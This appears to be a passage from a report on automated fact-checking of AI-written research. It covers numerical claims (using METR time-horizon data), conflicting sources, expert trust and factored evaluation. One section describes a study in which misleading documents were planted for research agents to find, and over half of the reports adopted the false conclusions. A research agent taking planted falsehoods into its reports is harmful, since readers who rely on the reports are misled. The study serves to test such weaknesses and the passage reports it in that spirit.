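A writer can turn the third claim into a lookup claim by attributing it, as in "A comparison of cities estimated that the subsidy reduced rent growth by three percentage points." As with Swanson's "might", this helps only if the checker keeps the qualification when it extracts the claim. Attribution can also make a report look more reliable than it is. A writer could describe five badly confounded studies accurately, leave out the one good trial, and still score perfectly on precision.

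## Calculations, estimates and extrapolations

Many claims contain a number that looks like a plain fact, but the evidence needed to settle them depends on how the author got the number. For example, the estimate that a housing subsidy slowed rent growth by three percentage points rests on a subtraction and on an assumption about what rents would have done without the subsidy, and a calculator can check only the subtraction.

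An author may copy a figure from a source or calculate one from published figures. A comparison needs figures with matching units, dates and definitions. An estimate depends on a statistical model as well as data, and an extrapolation extends a trend beyond the data.

One set of published results can illustrate all five. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software or research engineering. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. It also reports that time horizons doubled every 88.6 days in the data since 2024, and every 196.5 days in the data since 2019.

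| Kind of claim | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated figure | METR's table gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes | The table |
| Arithmetic | Doubling every 88.6 days means growing about 17 times a year | A calculator |
| Comparison | Opus 4.5's time horizon is 1.5 times that of OpenAI's GPT-5 | Two figures measured the same way, and a calculator |
| Estimate | Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person 320 minutes | A defensible choice of tasks and statistical model |
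| Extrapolation | A year later, the longest time horizon will be about 93 hours | A defensible choice of trend, or the later measurement |

### Arithmetic and comparisons

Converting a doubling time into yearly growth takes one line:

$$2^{365/88.6} \approx 17.4 \qquad\qquad 2^{365/196.5} \approx 3.6$$

A checker that finds the doubling times and runs this calculation can settle the claim about yearly growth, even if no page states it. But a claim's wording doesn't always determine which calculation to run. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and METR describes progress under the new tasks as "20% more rapid". That is roughly the fall in doubling time, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8, so a checker could get either figure without making an arithmetic mistake.

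Comparisons create more opportunities for error. On METR's old tasks, GPT-5 has a time horizon of 138 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 289 minutes, which is 2.1 times as long. On the new tasks, the figures are 214 and 320 minutes, so Opus 4.5's is 1.5 times as long. Dividing Opus 4.5's new figure by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3, which is not the ratio on either set of tasks.

The definitions must match too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, the older result, but as only 27 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) also warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI system can work independently. A report stating that Opus 4.5 can work alone for five hours would therefore misstate what was measured, even though the number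 is close to the published result.

Search helps with such problems because the definitions are usually published, though often in a footnote. According to one of METR's footnotes, the 196.5-day figure combines new results with results on the old tasks for models from before 2023. So the two doubling times differ slightly in method as well as in the years they cover.

### An estimate that depends on a model

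Nobody observed the figure of 320 minutes directly. METR gives a model 228 tasks, usually tries each one several times, and records whether it succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the probability of success is one half.

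METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake in how METR had fitted this curve. Until March 2026, the calculation included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's time horizon from 320 minutes to 256. A checker that finds only the January table would miss the correction.

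Even without mistakes, the result depends on choices that reasonable researchers could make differently. The table shows several analyses of Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon when METR published the correction.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusting for errors in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
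| Leaving out tasks with public solutions | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out those tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is surprising because better performance on short tasks leads to a shorter time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without these failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

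The result drops when the public tasks are left out, which might suggest that the model had seen their solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about 2025, when the best models had time horizons of one to four hours. It reports that METR's data contained only 14 tasks in that range.

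The human times are uncertain as well. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length.

The estimate still has some value. METR's range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and most alternative analyses of recent models stay within the published ranges. Researchers can also compare curves by how well each predicts results on tasks left out of the fit. The best curve in METR's test gave every model the same slope, and METR's figures imply that it puts Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. Such tests provide evidence about which curve to use, but someone has to run the analysis to get it.

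### Two forecasts from one table

The growth rates give two forecasts of the longest time horizon a year after Opus 4.5:

$$320 \times 17.4 \approx 5{,}560 \text{ minutes} \approx 93 \text{ hours}$$

$$320 \times 3.6 \approx 1{,}160 \text{ minutes} \approx 19 \text{ hours}$$

Both forecasts follow correctly from figures that METR published together. They differ only in whether the trend starts in 2024 or 2019. Starting in 2023 gives a third answer, about 37 hours. These calculations illustrate inference and are not current forecasts, because they start from a January table that METR has since corrected. If the correction lowered the starting figure by the full 20%, the forecasts using the 2024 and 2019 trends would fall to about 74 and 15 hours. The 74-hour forecast would probably fall further, because cutting recent results more than older ones also lengthens the doubling time.

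Calculation alone can't determine which year a trend should start from. A forecaster might prefer recent data because AI companies have changed how they train models, or prefer the longer record because a few unusual models affect it less. People who follow these results have used both. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The essay also describes forecasts made only a month earlier as already much too conservative.

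*METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. Someone who accepts this argument would not simply extend the recent trend, even if it fits the recent data best. The disagreement is then a causal one, about what drives progress.

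A writer can make the forecast checkable by stating its condition, as in "if the trend since 2024 continues for a year, the time horizon will reach about 93 hours". A checker can confirm that statement with arithmetic. Only later measurements can show whether the trend continues, and even those may not settle it. None of METR's current tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so they could not directly test a 93-hour time horizon.

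Financial forecasts are easier to score because companies publish their results. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of measures such as revenue and profit with what companies later reported. The average error was 17.1% for analysts at one financial firm and between 17.5% and 27.6% for four AI research agents. But the researchers generated some of the AI reports after the real results were public. They told the agents to use only earlier information, and nearly all the citations were to earlier sources. This makes it less likely that the agents used the real results, but doesn't rule it out.

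### How checkers perform on numerical claims

Most early datasets for automated checking contained few claims that required calculation. In FEVEROUS, a collection of 87,026 claims about Wikipedia text and tables, only about 10% needed numerical reasoning. SCITAB (2023) contains 1,225 claims to check against tables in computer science papers. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tests programs on 15,514 public numerical claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated.

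One of these claims is that under a Republican tax plan, American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The verdict is "false" because the increase applied to only 8 million of the nearly 122 million households in the bottom three fifths of incomes. A checker that only matched numbers would approve the claim, since the evidence contains both $86,000 and $794.

The programs had to label each claim true, false or conflicting. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper from a competition with the same labels, explains that "conflicting" covers ambiguous or partly supportive evidence as well as contradictions. The best program in QuanTemp scored 58.3 on macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally. Always answering "false" scored 24.2.

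Better evidence helped only moderately. One small language model trained to assign the labels scored 57.1 with evidence from a search and 62.9 when given the fact-checkers' own written justifications instead. Even with those explanations of the correct answer, the model often assigned the wrong label.

In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) had a language model read the fact-checkers' justifications and write the search queries that a fact-checker might have used. With these queries, the share of relevant evidence in the top ten results rose from 32% to 54%. Real checkers wouldn't have the justifications, so this result shows roughly what excellent searching could achieve.

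| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 63.2 | 50.7 |
| The claim and evidence from searching for it | 66.5 | 55.3 |
| The claim and evidence from the better queries | 66.5 | 58.9 |

The better queries did not improve accuracy. Macro-F1 rose because performance on conflicting claims improved, while performance on true claims got worse. The top row also shows a weakness in the benchmark, since a classifier that saw no evidence was right 63.2% of the time. This is partly because 57% of the test claims are false and partly, it seems, because the wording of the claims gives clues.

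The researchers attribute the small gain to the models' poor understanding of numbers. That is plausible, but the classifier received only three snippets per claim, which may have left out some of the relevant evidence.

Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, found a similar weakness in larger language models. They estimate that in about 34% of QuanTemp claims, the model has relevant evidence but misinterprets it or abandons a correct line of reasoning. One claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed this, and another gave the total as 3,718 million dollars. The model treated the two amounts as different and answered "conflicting", although they are about the same at the exchange rate of the time.

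Generating several lines of reasoning and training a second model to choose among them improved performance by 18.8% over a single attempt. The CheckThat! competition adopted this approach for its 2026 task on numerical claims. Each claim in the training data comes with 20 lines of reasoning from GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). The competing programs must rank the lines of reasoning and give a verdict. A line of reasoning counts as useful if it leads to the correct verdict, even if it gets there through a wrong calculation.

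*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 59.0 on the English test claims, but an F1 of only 12.7 on conflicting claims. Splitting claims into parts lowered the macro-F1 to 55.8. In training, each part kept the label of the whole claim, so the accurate half of a false claim would also have been labeled false. In QuanTemp, by contrast, turning a claim into several questions improved results, largely because the questions led to better evidence.

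Most of these scores come from small or older models, so they don't measure the best systems available in late 2026. But stronger models have related difficulties, as their derivation errors in DeepWeb-Bench showed.

### Whether code closes the gap

A checker can fail to find the right figures, choose the wrong calculation or make an arithmetic mistake. The table gives examples of each.

| Error | Kenyan remittances | Time horizons | What would help |
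|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Not finding the exchange rate for 2021 | Finding only GPT-5's old result | Better search and reading |
| Choice of calculation | Comparing shillings with dollars directly | Dividing 320 by 138 | Checking units and definitions |
| Arithmetic | Multiplying incorrectly | Getting 12 instead of 17 for yearly growth | A calculator or code |

A checker that can write and run code should make very few arithmetic errors. QuanTemp and its 2025 successor don't compare the same checker with and without code, so they can't show how much running code would improve the verdicts. Their examples suggest that arithmetic is often not the main difficulty. To check the tax claim, the model has to notice which households the $794 applies to. Checking the remittance claim takes one multiplication, but the model first has to recognise that the currencies differ.

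Haque and colleagues provide indirect evidence from tests of four AI agents that write financial reports. Each agent's cited sources supported its numerical claims less often than its descriptive ones. The gap was smallest for OpenAI's agent, the only one for which they list code execution as a feature. Its sources supported 84.9% of numerical claims and 89.4% of descriptive ones, compared with 73.7% and 88.7% for Perplexity's. The agents also used different language models and search engines, so code execution may have contributed little to the smaller gap.

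These percentages also depend on how the checking works. Haque and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if it is not present in the cited sources. An agent that correctly calculates a growth rate from two published revenue figures could therefore lose credit unless the checker repeats the calculation.

Code may be more useful for showing how much an estimate depends on its assumptions. METR publishes the data behind its time horizons, so a checker could fit several curves, leave out different groups of tasks and report the range of results. For Opus 4.6, this would show that the estimate of 12 hours can fall to about 7 without the public tasks. For the forecast from Opus 4.5, the program could report 93, 37 and 19 hours, each with the starting year that produces it.

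## Claims on which sources disagree

METR's two doubling times don't contradict each other, because they cover different years. Reading the details resolves many apparent conflicts between sources like this one. Others persist because people who have read all the evidence still disagree about what it shows.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a quarter of questions bring up contradictory evidence, even when the questions are unambiguous. Annotators testing VeriScore for Song and colleagues found conflicting results for only 2.2% of claims, probably in part because they saw only snippets. A checker that reads whole documents is likely to find more conflicts, so its rule for handling them matters more.

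### Which conflicts more searching can resolve

| Reason for the conflict | Example | What more searching can do |
|---|---|---|
| One source is out of date | Two pages give the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin, in different years | Usually resolves it, if the figures have dates |
| The sources define a term differently | One agency calls the sweetener aspartame "possibly carcinogenic", and others call it safe | Often resolves it, by splitting the claim in two |
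| Studies had different results | Animal studies of artificial sweeteners raised concerns, and earlier studies of people did not | Sometimes resolves it, if a later review explains the difference |
| Informed experts weigh the evidence differently | Designers disagree about whether endless scrolling is good web design | Describes the dispute but rarely settles it |

Dates resolve a conflict between sources only if they show when each figure was measured rather than when the page was published. An article from 2026 can repeat a population count from 2010, so a checker that prefers the newest page may choose the older number.

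In the aspartame example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer at all, while food regulators decide whether the amounts people consume are safe. Both can be right about aspartame, and a checker that finds what each one assesses can report their claims as compatible.

Studies may disagree because they used different doses or different patients, or by chance. A systematic review can sometimes identify the cause, but if nobody has done one, or the studies are all weak, someone has to run a better study. Disputes among experts can also involve values. For example, whether endless scrolling is good design depends partly on whether the designer wants visitors to stay or to find things quickly.

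Sources also conflict when one of them is wrong. Liu and colleagues' test material includes passages that attribute *Dreams from My Father* to Joe Biden instead of Barack Obama, a conflict that could be resolved by checking a library catalogue.

### How two rules label the same claim

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that give opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. One page, from Medical News Today, reports a 13% higher risk of cancer in people who consumed large quantities of artificial sweeteners. It quotes a professor who considers the evidence from animal studies strong. The other page, from Reuters, notes that regulators around the world have authorised aspartame after reviewing the evidence.

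Suppose a report states that aspartame is safe, and a checker judges that one page contradicts this and another supports it. VeriScore labels the claim inconclusive regardless of the quality of the two sources, and its score then counts the claim as unsupported.

DeepFact-Bench (Huang et al.) uses a different rule. A claim can count as supported despite a contradicting source, as long as that source is less credible than the supporting evidence. The verdict then depends on how the checker ranks the sources' credibility.

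| The checker's ranking | VeriScore's rule | DeepFact's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators are more credible than the study and the professor | Unsupported | Supported |
| Both sides are equally credible | Unsupported | Inconclusive |
| The study and the professor are more credible | Unsupported | Contradictory |

Huang and colleagues' definitions don't include a credibility scale, so whoever applies the rule must supply one. Two careful annotators could read the same pages, agree on each page's content, and still choose different labels.

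VeriScore's rule avoids this problem, but it lets one bad page block a true claim, even if nine others support it. Liu and colleagues point out that FActScore and SAFE can err in the opposite direction. They treat all the retrieved documents as one source, so a single supporting document may be enough, whatever the others contain. In their example, an answer with six claims would get a perfect FActScore, although at least one document contradicts four of them.

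DeepFact's rule seems the best of these for research reports, since a checker that can't discount a bad source will often be wrong on the open web. But under this rule, the hard part is ranking the sources rather than reading them.

### Why counting sources misleads

A checker could avoid ranking sources by going with the majority. That works only if the sources reached their conclusions separately. Let H be a claim that is as likely to be true as false before anyone checks it. Three sources confirm it, and each is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. If they are independent, each multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4:

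$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{three confirm})}{P(\text{not } H \mid \text{three confirm})} = 1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

Odds of 64 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. If two of the sources copied the third, they would have repeated its claim whether or not it was true, so they add no evidence. The odds are then only 4 to 1, or 80%.

Copying matters more when sources disagree, because it can reverse the answer. Every original source in the table is still right 80% of the time.

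| What the search returns | Where the pages come from | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Three pages confirm | Three independent sources | 98% |
| Three pages confirm | One source and two copies | 80% |
| Three pages confirm, two deny | Five independent sources | 80% |
| Three pages confirm, two deny | The confirming pages share one source, and the others are independent | 20% |

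In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses this problem for human experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers who agree with the guru provide no more evidence than the guru alone. More generally, he holds that a second person's agreement adds evidence only if, given that the first person believes the claim, the second is more likely to believe it when it is true than when it is false.

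Sources can be partly independent. Suppose a second website copies the first website's verdict half the time and otherwise checks the claim itself, with 80% accuracy. Once the first website has confirmed a claim, the second will confirm it 90% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The second website's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 instead of 4. Together, the two confirmations make the claim about 86% likely, compared with 94% if the websites were fully independent.

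According to Goldman, a second expert can become independent by using separate evidence or by critically examining the first expert's reasons. So an article by someone who reanalysed the sweetener data would add evidence, while a rewritten press release would not. Wan and colleagues collected the Medical News Today and Reuters pages as evidence for opposite answers, but both pages appear to describe the same French study, so a checker should count that study once.

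Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. It might fail if the followers choose well whom to follow. If several careful editors republish a little-known researcher's result, their choice may be evidence that the researcher is reliable. In the calculation above, the copies add nothing partly because the reader already knows that the original is right 80% of the time.

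A checker can reduce double counting by tracing each page to the study or document behind it. Hidden dependence is harder to find. In a pilot for DeepFact-Bench, Huang and colleagues noticed that a second annotator from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first. This could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Uscinski suspected something similar when fact-checkers agreed on causal claims.

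### How a layperson can choose between experts

Goldman mainly asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. The layperson can't judge most of the evidence directly because they lack the expertise. Goldman proposes five kinds of indirect evidence, and a search can find some of each.

| Sign of expertise | What a search can find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
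| One expert answers objections that the other can't | Published debates and replies | Whether the answers are correct |
| Other experts agree | Position statements and citation counts | Whether they reached their views independently |
| Other experts vouch for the person | Degrees, posts and prizes | Whether those who awarded them are reliable |
| The expert has no distorting interest | Employers and declared funding | Undeclared interests, or a bias shared by a whole field |
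| The expert has often been right before | Past predictions and their outcomes | A record on questions like this one |

Goldman regards information about interests as relatively easy to get, and it can be important. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This doesn't prove bias, because companies may have chosen to test more promising drugs. In the Reuters article, the critics of the IARC's review speak for trade associations of sweetener and drinks companies, which is a reason to discount their criticism but not to conclude that it is wrong.

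Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but everyone there will know on the day. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things has earned some trust on the next question. But many disputed claims never become this easy to check, such as whether aspartame raises the risk of cancer by a few per cent.

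Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that these signs distinguish good experts from bad ones, but doubts that laypeople can use them when they don't already know whom to trust. For example, most climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and dissenters reply that the agreement is groupthink. To judge that reply, a layperson would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on one another. All scientists rely on colleagues to some extent, and the right amount varies between fields. Citation counts don't settle the matter either, because a field may ignore a critic for doing poor work or for being an outsider.

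Levy concludes that signs of reliability, such as citations and credentials, mainly extend trust from sources people already accept to new ones. If a claim checker's designers start with major journals and public health agencies, it can use these signs to find other reliable sources, but not to show a sceptic that the journals deserve trust. For most claims this matters little, because both sides of the dispute accept the same institutions.

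Unlike Goldman's layperson, a language model may have learned much of the relevant science in training. It might therefore judge the experts' arguments directly, at least in well-documented fields, but experiments would have to show whether it does.

### How models weigh conflicting pages

Wan and colleagues gave language models a contentious question with two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and told them to use only that text. They counted how often the models gave the answer each paragraph supported. Adding an opening line that stated the question to a paragraph made the models choose that paragraph's answer substantially more often, although the line contained no evidence. Adding scientific references had a neutral or negative effect.

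Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, but the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs the models favored. The models included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so these results are now mostly of historical interest.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tests whether conflicting evidence makes models less sure of their answers. The models' confidence tended to fall, but the drop was not statistically significant. Only GPT-4o, under one method of measuring confidence, became both less confident and less accurate.

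By 2026, models had become good at recognising conflicts between documents they were given. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each claim with each document separately and decide whether some documents supported the claim while others contradicted it. The model was right on 93% of 2,293 examples. About half of the conflicts came from datasets that add false passages to real ones, which may be easier to spot than a subtle scientific disagreement. The model also didn't have to find the documents or decide which side was right.

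Acknowledging in an answer that sources conflict is a different skill. Liu and colleagues gave 100 of Wan and colleagues' questions, along with the conflicting passages, to GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B. About half of the claims in the models' answers had passages both for and against them. Instructions to be more balanced changed this share by less than two percentage points, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with one of the instructions.

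Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether misleading documents change the conclusions of research agents. They used 100 research tasks, each with a hand-checked false conclusion, and six combinations of open-source agents and language models. Without a misleading document, no report adopted the false conclusion. When one was available, an average of 54.7% of reports did. The researchers put the document where the agent could find it, so the result doesn't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

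More documents made little difference to these agents, and the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial system tested separately, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. That increase is what one would expect if the system treated repetition as confirmation.

The open-source agents also adopted the false conclusion more often when the document seemed to come from a prestigious institution (61.0% of reports) than when it seemed to come from an obscure one (46.2%). For Gemini Deep Research, the figures were 54% and 8%. Preferring prestigious institutions, which is roughly DeepFact's rule, is often sensible, but it protects a checker only if the checker confirms that the institution published the document.

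Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five language models with search access had all identified as misleading. Three of those models also ran the research agents, which still adopted many of the false conclusions. This suggests that a model is more critical when someone asks it directly whether a document is true than when it is collecting material for a report. That is encouraging for claim checkers, which ask the direct question. But the researchers had excluded every document that fooled any of the five models, so the experiment can't show how often a direct check would fail.

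The researchers also had an agent check and correct the finished reports claim by claim, much as a claim checker does. For one of the open-source agents, the share of reports with the false conclusion fell from between 60% and 76%, depending on the language model, to between 20% and 58%. The checking agent searched the same collection of documents, so it could find the misleading ones again and accept them.

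### Returning a map of the disagreement

When a conflict remains after a thorough search, a checker can describe it instead of choosing a side. For the claim that aspartame is safe, it might report:

- Regulators in many countries have authorised aspartame after reviewing the evidence.
- The IARC classifies it as "possibly carcinogenic", which is a judgment about the evidence and not about the risk from normal amounts.
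- A French study of about 100,000 adults linked higher sweetener consumption to a slightly higher risk of cancer but could not show that sweeteners were the cause.
- Trade associations, whose members have a financial interest, have criticised the IARC's review.

This answer separates differences in definition from scientific uncertainty, counts the French study once, and identifies who has a stake in the claim. A reader who ranks the sources differently can reach a different conclusion without repeating the search.

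Rasheed and colleagues similarly recommend that each research agent keep a record linking every claim to the evidence for and against it, and they propose judging agents partly on whether their reports disclose contradictions. They cite tests in which research agents gave strongly one-sided answers to debate questions. Liu and colleagues found that a model answered a set of misleading questions more truthfully when it was told about the conflicts in its evidence.

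A map of conflicting sources can make a settled question look open. Goldman notes that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson would not have to give them more credence. A map that listed the two views side by side would hide the difference in evidence. Describing a conflict therefore still involves some ranking of sources, although the reader can at least inspect that ranking.

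Liu and colleagues' two scores show how hard it is to summarize in one number which sources support or contradict an answer's claims. The first score is the share of claims that have documents both for and against them, and lower is better. An answer whose claims are contradicted by every document would therefore get zero, the best possible score. On a settled question, a single inaccurate page can worsen the score of a plain true statement, while "most sources agree, but one does not" would not be penalized. The second score is the average, across claims, of the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim. It penalizes an answer that every document contradicts, but it weights all documents equally, so ten copies of a press release count for more than two independent studies.

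Ranking language models by accuracy requires a single score for each model, and how that score treats contested claims can decide the ranking. Suppose one model's answer has eight supported claims and two false ones, while another's has seven supported claims and three on which good sources disagree. The first model ranks higher, 80% to 70%, if contested claims count as unsupported, but the second ranks higher, 100% to 80%, if they are left out.

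## Factored evaluation and the assumption that parts are easier to judge

Factored evaluation reaches a hard judgment by combining many small verdicts, as when two models are ranked by their supported claims. It grew out of Factored Cognition, a project that the non-profit research organisation Ought described in 2018. Someone facing a hard question would write subquestions and pass each one to another person, who saw only that subquestion and had about 15 minutes for it. That person could write further subquestions, forming a tree. Ought first studied how people could produce answers this way, then in 2019 turned to factored evaluation, in which people judge answers that an expert has already produced.

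Factored evaluation was meant to let a weaker judge oversee a stronger system. An AI system may write an analysis that no single reader has the time or knowledge to check. If people can judge each small step, a group of them might be able to judge the whole, even though none of them could have written it. Less capable AI models that people already trust could do some of the judging.

This depends on three assumptions:

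1. Someone can find subquestions whose answers would settle the original question.
2. Each subquestion is easier to judge than the original.
3. Someone can combine the answers without introducing serious errors.

A claim checker finds its subquestions by listing what a text asserts, and language models do this fairly well. *VetScore* (2026) describes a checker for long answers to veterinary questions. Its developers checked how it split 120 random passages and found problems in 11, such as a slight change in meaning. Correcting those splits made little difference to the scores.

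But a conclusion may depend on an assumption that the text doesn't state. For example, an estimate that a housing subsidy lowered rents depends on the assumption that, without the subsidy, rents would have risen equally in the cities that received it and those that didn't. If a report leaves this assumption out, a program that only splits the text into parts won't check it.

Lookup claims usually satisfy the assumption that the parts are easier to judge. Finding the year NVIDIA was founded is much easier than judging a history of the company. An inference claim may be no easier to judge on its own. If the checker turns "the subsidy lowered rents" into a leaf question, that question is as hard as it was in the report, and may be harder because the judge no longer sees the surrounding statistics and reasoning.

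### Combining the verdicts

Suppose a text makes 20 claims, each 95% likely to be true, and the claims are independent. The probability that all of them are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A checker's own mistakes accumulate in the same way, which may partly explain why SAFE recognised so few of the supported sentences in DeepFact-Bench.

Real claims often depend on one another. If all 20 came from one source that was either entirely right or entirely wrong, they would all be true 95% of the time. The individual probabilities alone aren't enough to distinguish this case from one where the claims are independent.

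How well the claims support a conclusion also depends on how many of them it needs. If three independent premises are each 70% likely to be true, a conclusion that needs all three has a 34% chance of being supported, while a conclusion that needs any one of them has a 97% chance. A list of atomic claims doesn't show whether the conclusion needs all of them or only one.

Most claim checkers avoid the problem by reporting the share of claims that are supported, which gives a fatal error the same weight as a trivial one. An answer about a cat in pain might make 19 correct claims and also say that paracetamol, which can kill cats, is safe for them. It would score 95%, the same as a 20-claim answer whose only mistake was the year a drug went on sale.

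VetScore gives riskier claims more weight. Suppose the paracetamol claim counted ten times as much as each of the others, a weight invented for this example. The score would fall to 19/29, or 66%, which might still look acceptable even though the answer could kill the cat. Someone also has to choose the weights, which requires knowing what a reader might do because of each claim.

Other rules let one bad claim lower the overall score more. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) uses the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight than an ordinary average does. The table applies four rules to 20 claims, each scored by the checker's estimate of how likely the evidence is to support it.

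| Rule | All 20 claims score 0.95 | 19 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Multiplying the claims' scores gives a low result even for a text with no weak claims. Using the lowest score catches a bad claim, but a single mistaken verdict can then fail a sound text, so Hu and colleagues avoided it. One bad claim lowers the harmonic mean less in a longer text. The mean is 0.21 when one of 5 claims is bad and 0.66 when one of 40 is. Hu and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as supported, so the longer text would pass.

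### When splitting claims helps a checker

Hu and colleagues tested whether splitting a text leads to better verdicts than judging it whole. They took three splitting methods from FActScore, VeriScore and the WiCE dataset. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and two models trained to decide whether a document supports a claim, AlignScore and MiniCheck. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest judge and AlignScore the weakest.

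The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing would score 50.

| Text and judge | Not split | VeriScore's method | WiCE's method | FActScore's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
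| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the short Wikipedia claims, two of the methods helped AlignScore slightly, but all three hurt MiniCheck. MiniCheck did a little better with two of the methods on ChatGPT's longer answers. GPT-4o-mini dropped more than seven points with FActScore's method, which splits claims most finely.

Hu and colleagues explain this pattern as a trade-off. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but each split and each search can go wrong. In their formula, the gain from splitting is

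$$\Delta = A(k_d)\,(1-E) - A(k_o)\,(1-e_r)$$

Here A is the judge's accuracy at a given level of complexity, k_o is the complexity of the original text, and k_d is the complexity of the pieces. The error rate for a single search is e_r, and E is the combined error rate from splitting the text and searching for every piece.

Suppose e_r is 5% and E is 15% (both numbers are invented). If splitting raises a weak judge's accuracy from 60% to 80%, the result improves from 57% to 68%. If it raises a strong judge's accuracy only from 85% to 90%, the result falls from 81% to 77%. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error rates, so the formula is an explanation rather than a prediction.

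Another test of the trade-off had GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of pieces. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six pieces, but fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Some errors come from lost context. One text stated that the success of the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, would depend on several factors, including its performance in combat. FActScore's method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits what the factor affects. VeriScore's method left the sentence out. Hu and colleagues also found splits that dropped causal or comparative links, as happens when a checker splits the sentence about Chuck Norris's "solidified" reputation.

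A model can repair some of this damage. GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 when it revised FActScore's splits using feedback on their errors, slightly above the 65.3 it achieved without splitting.

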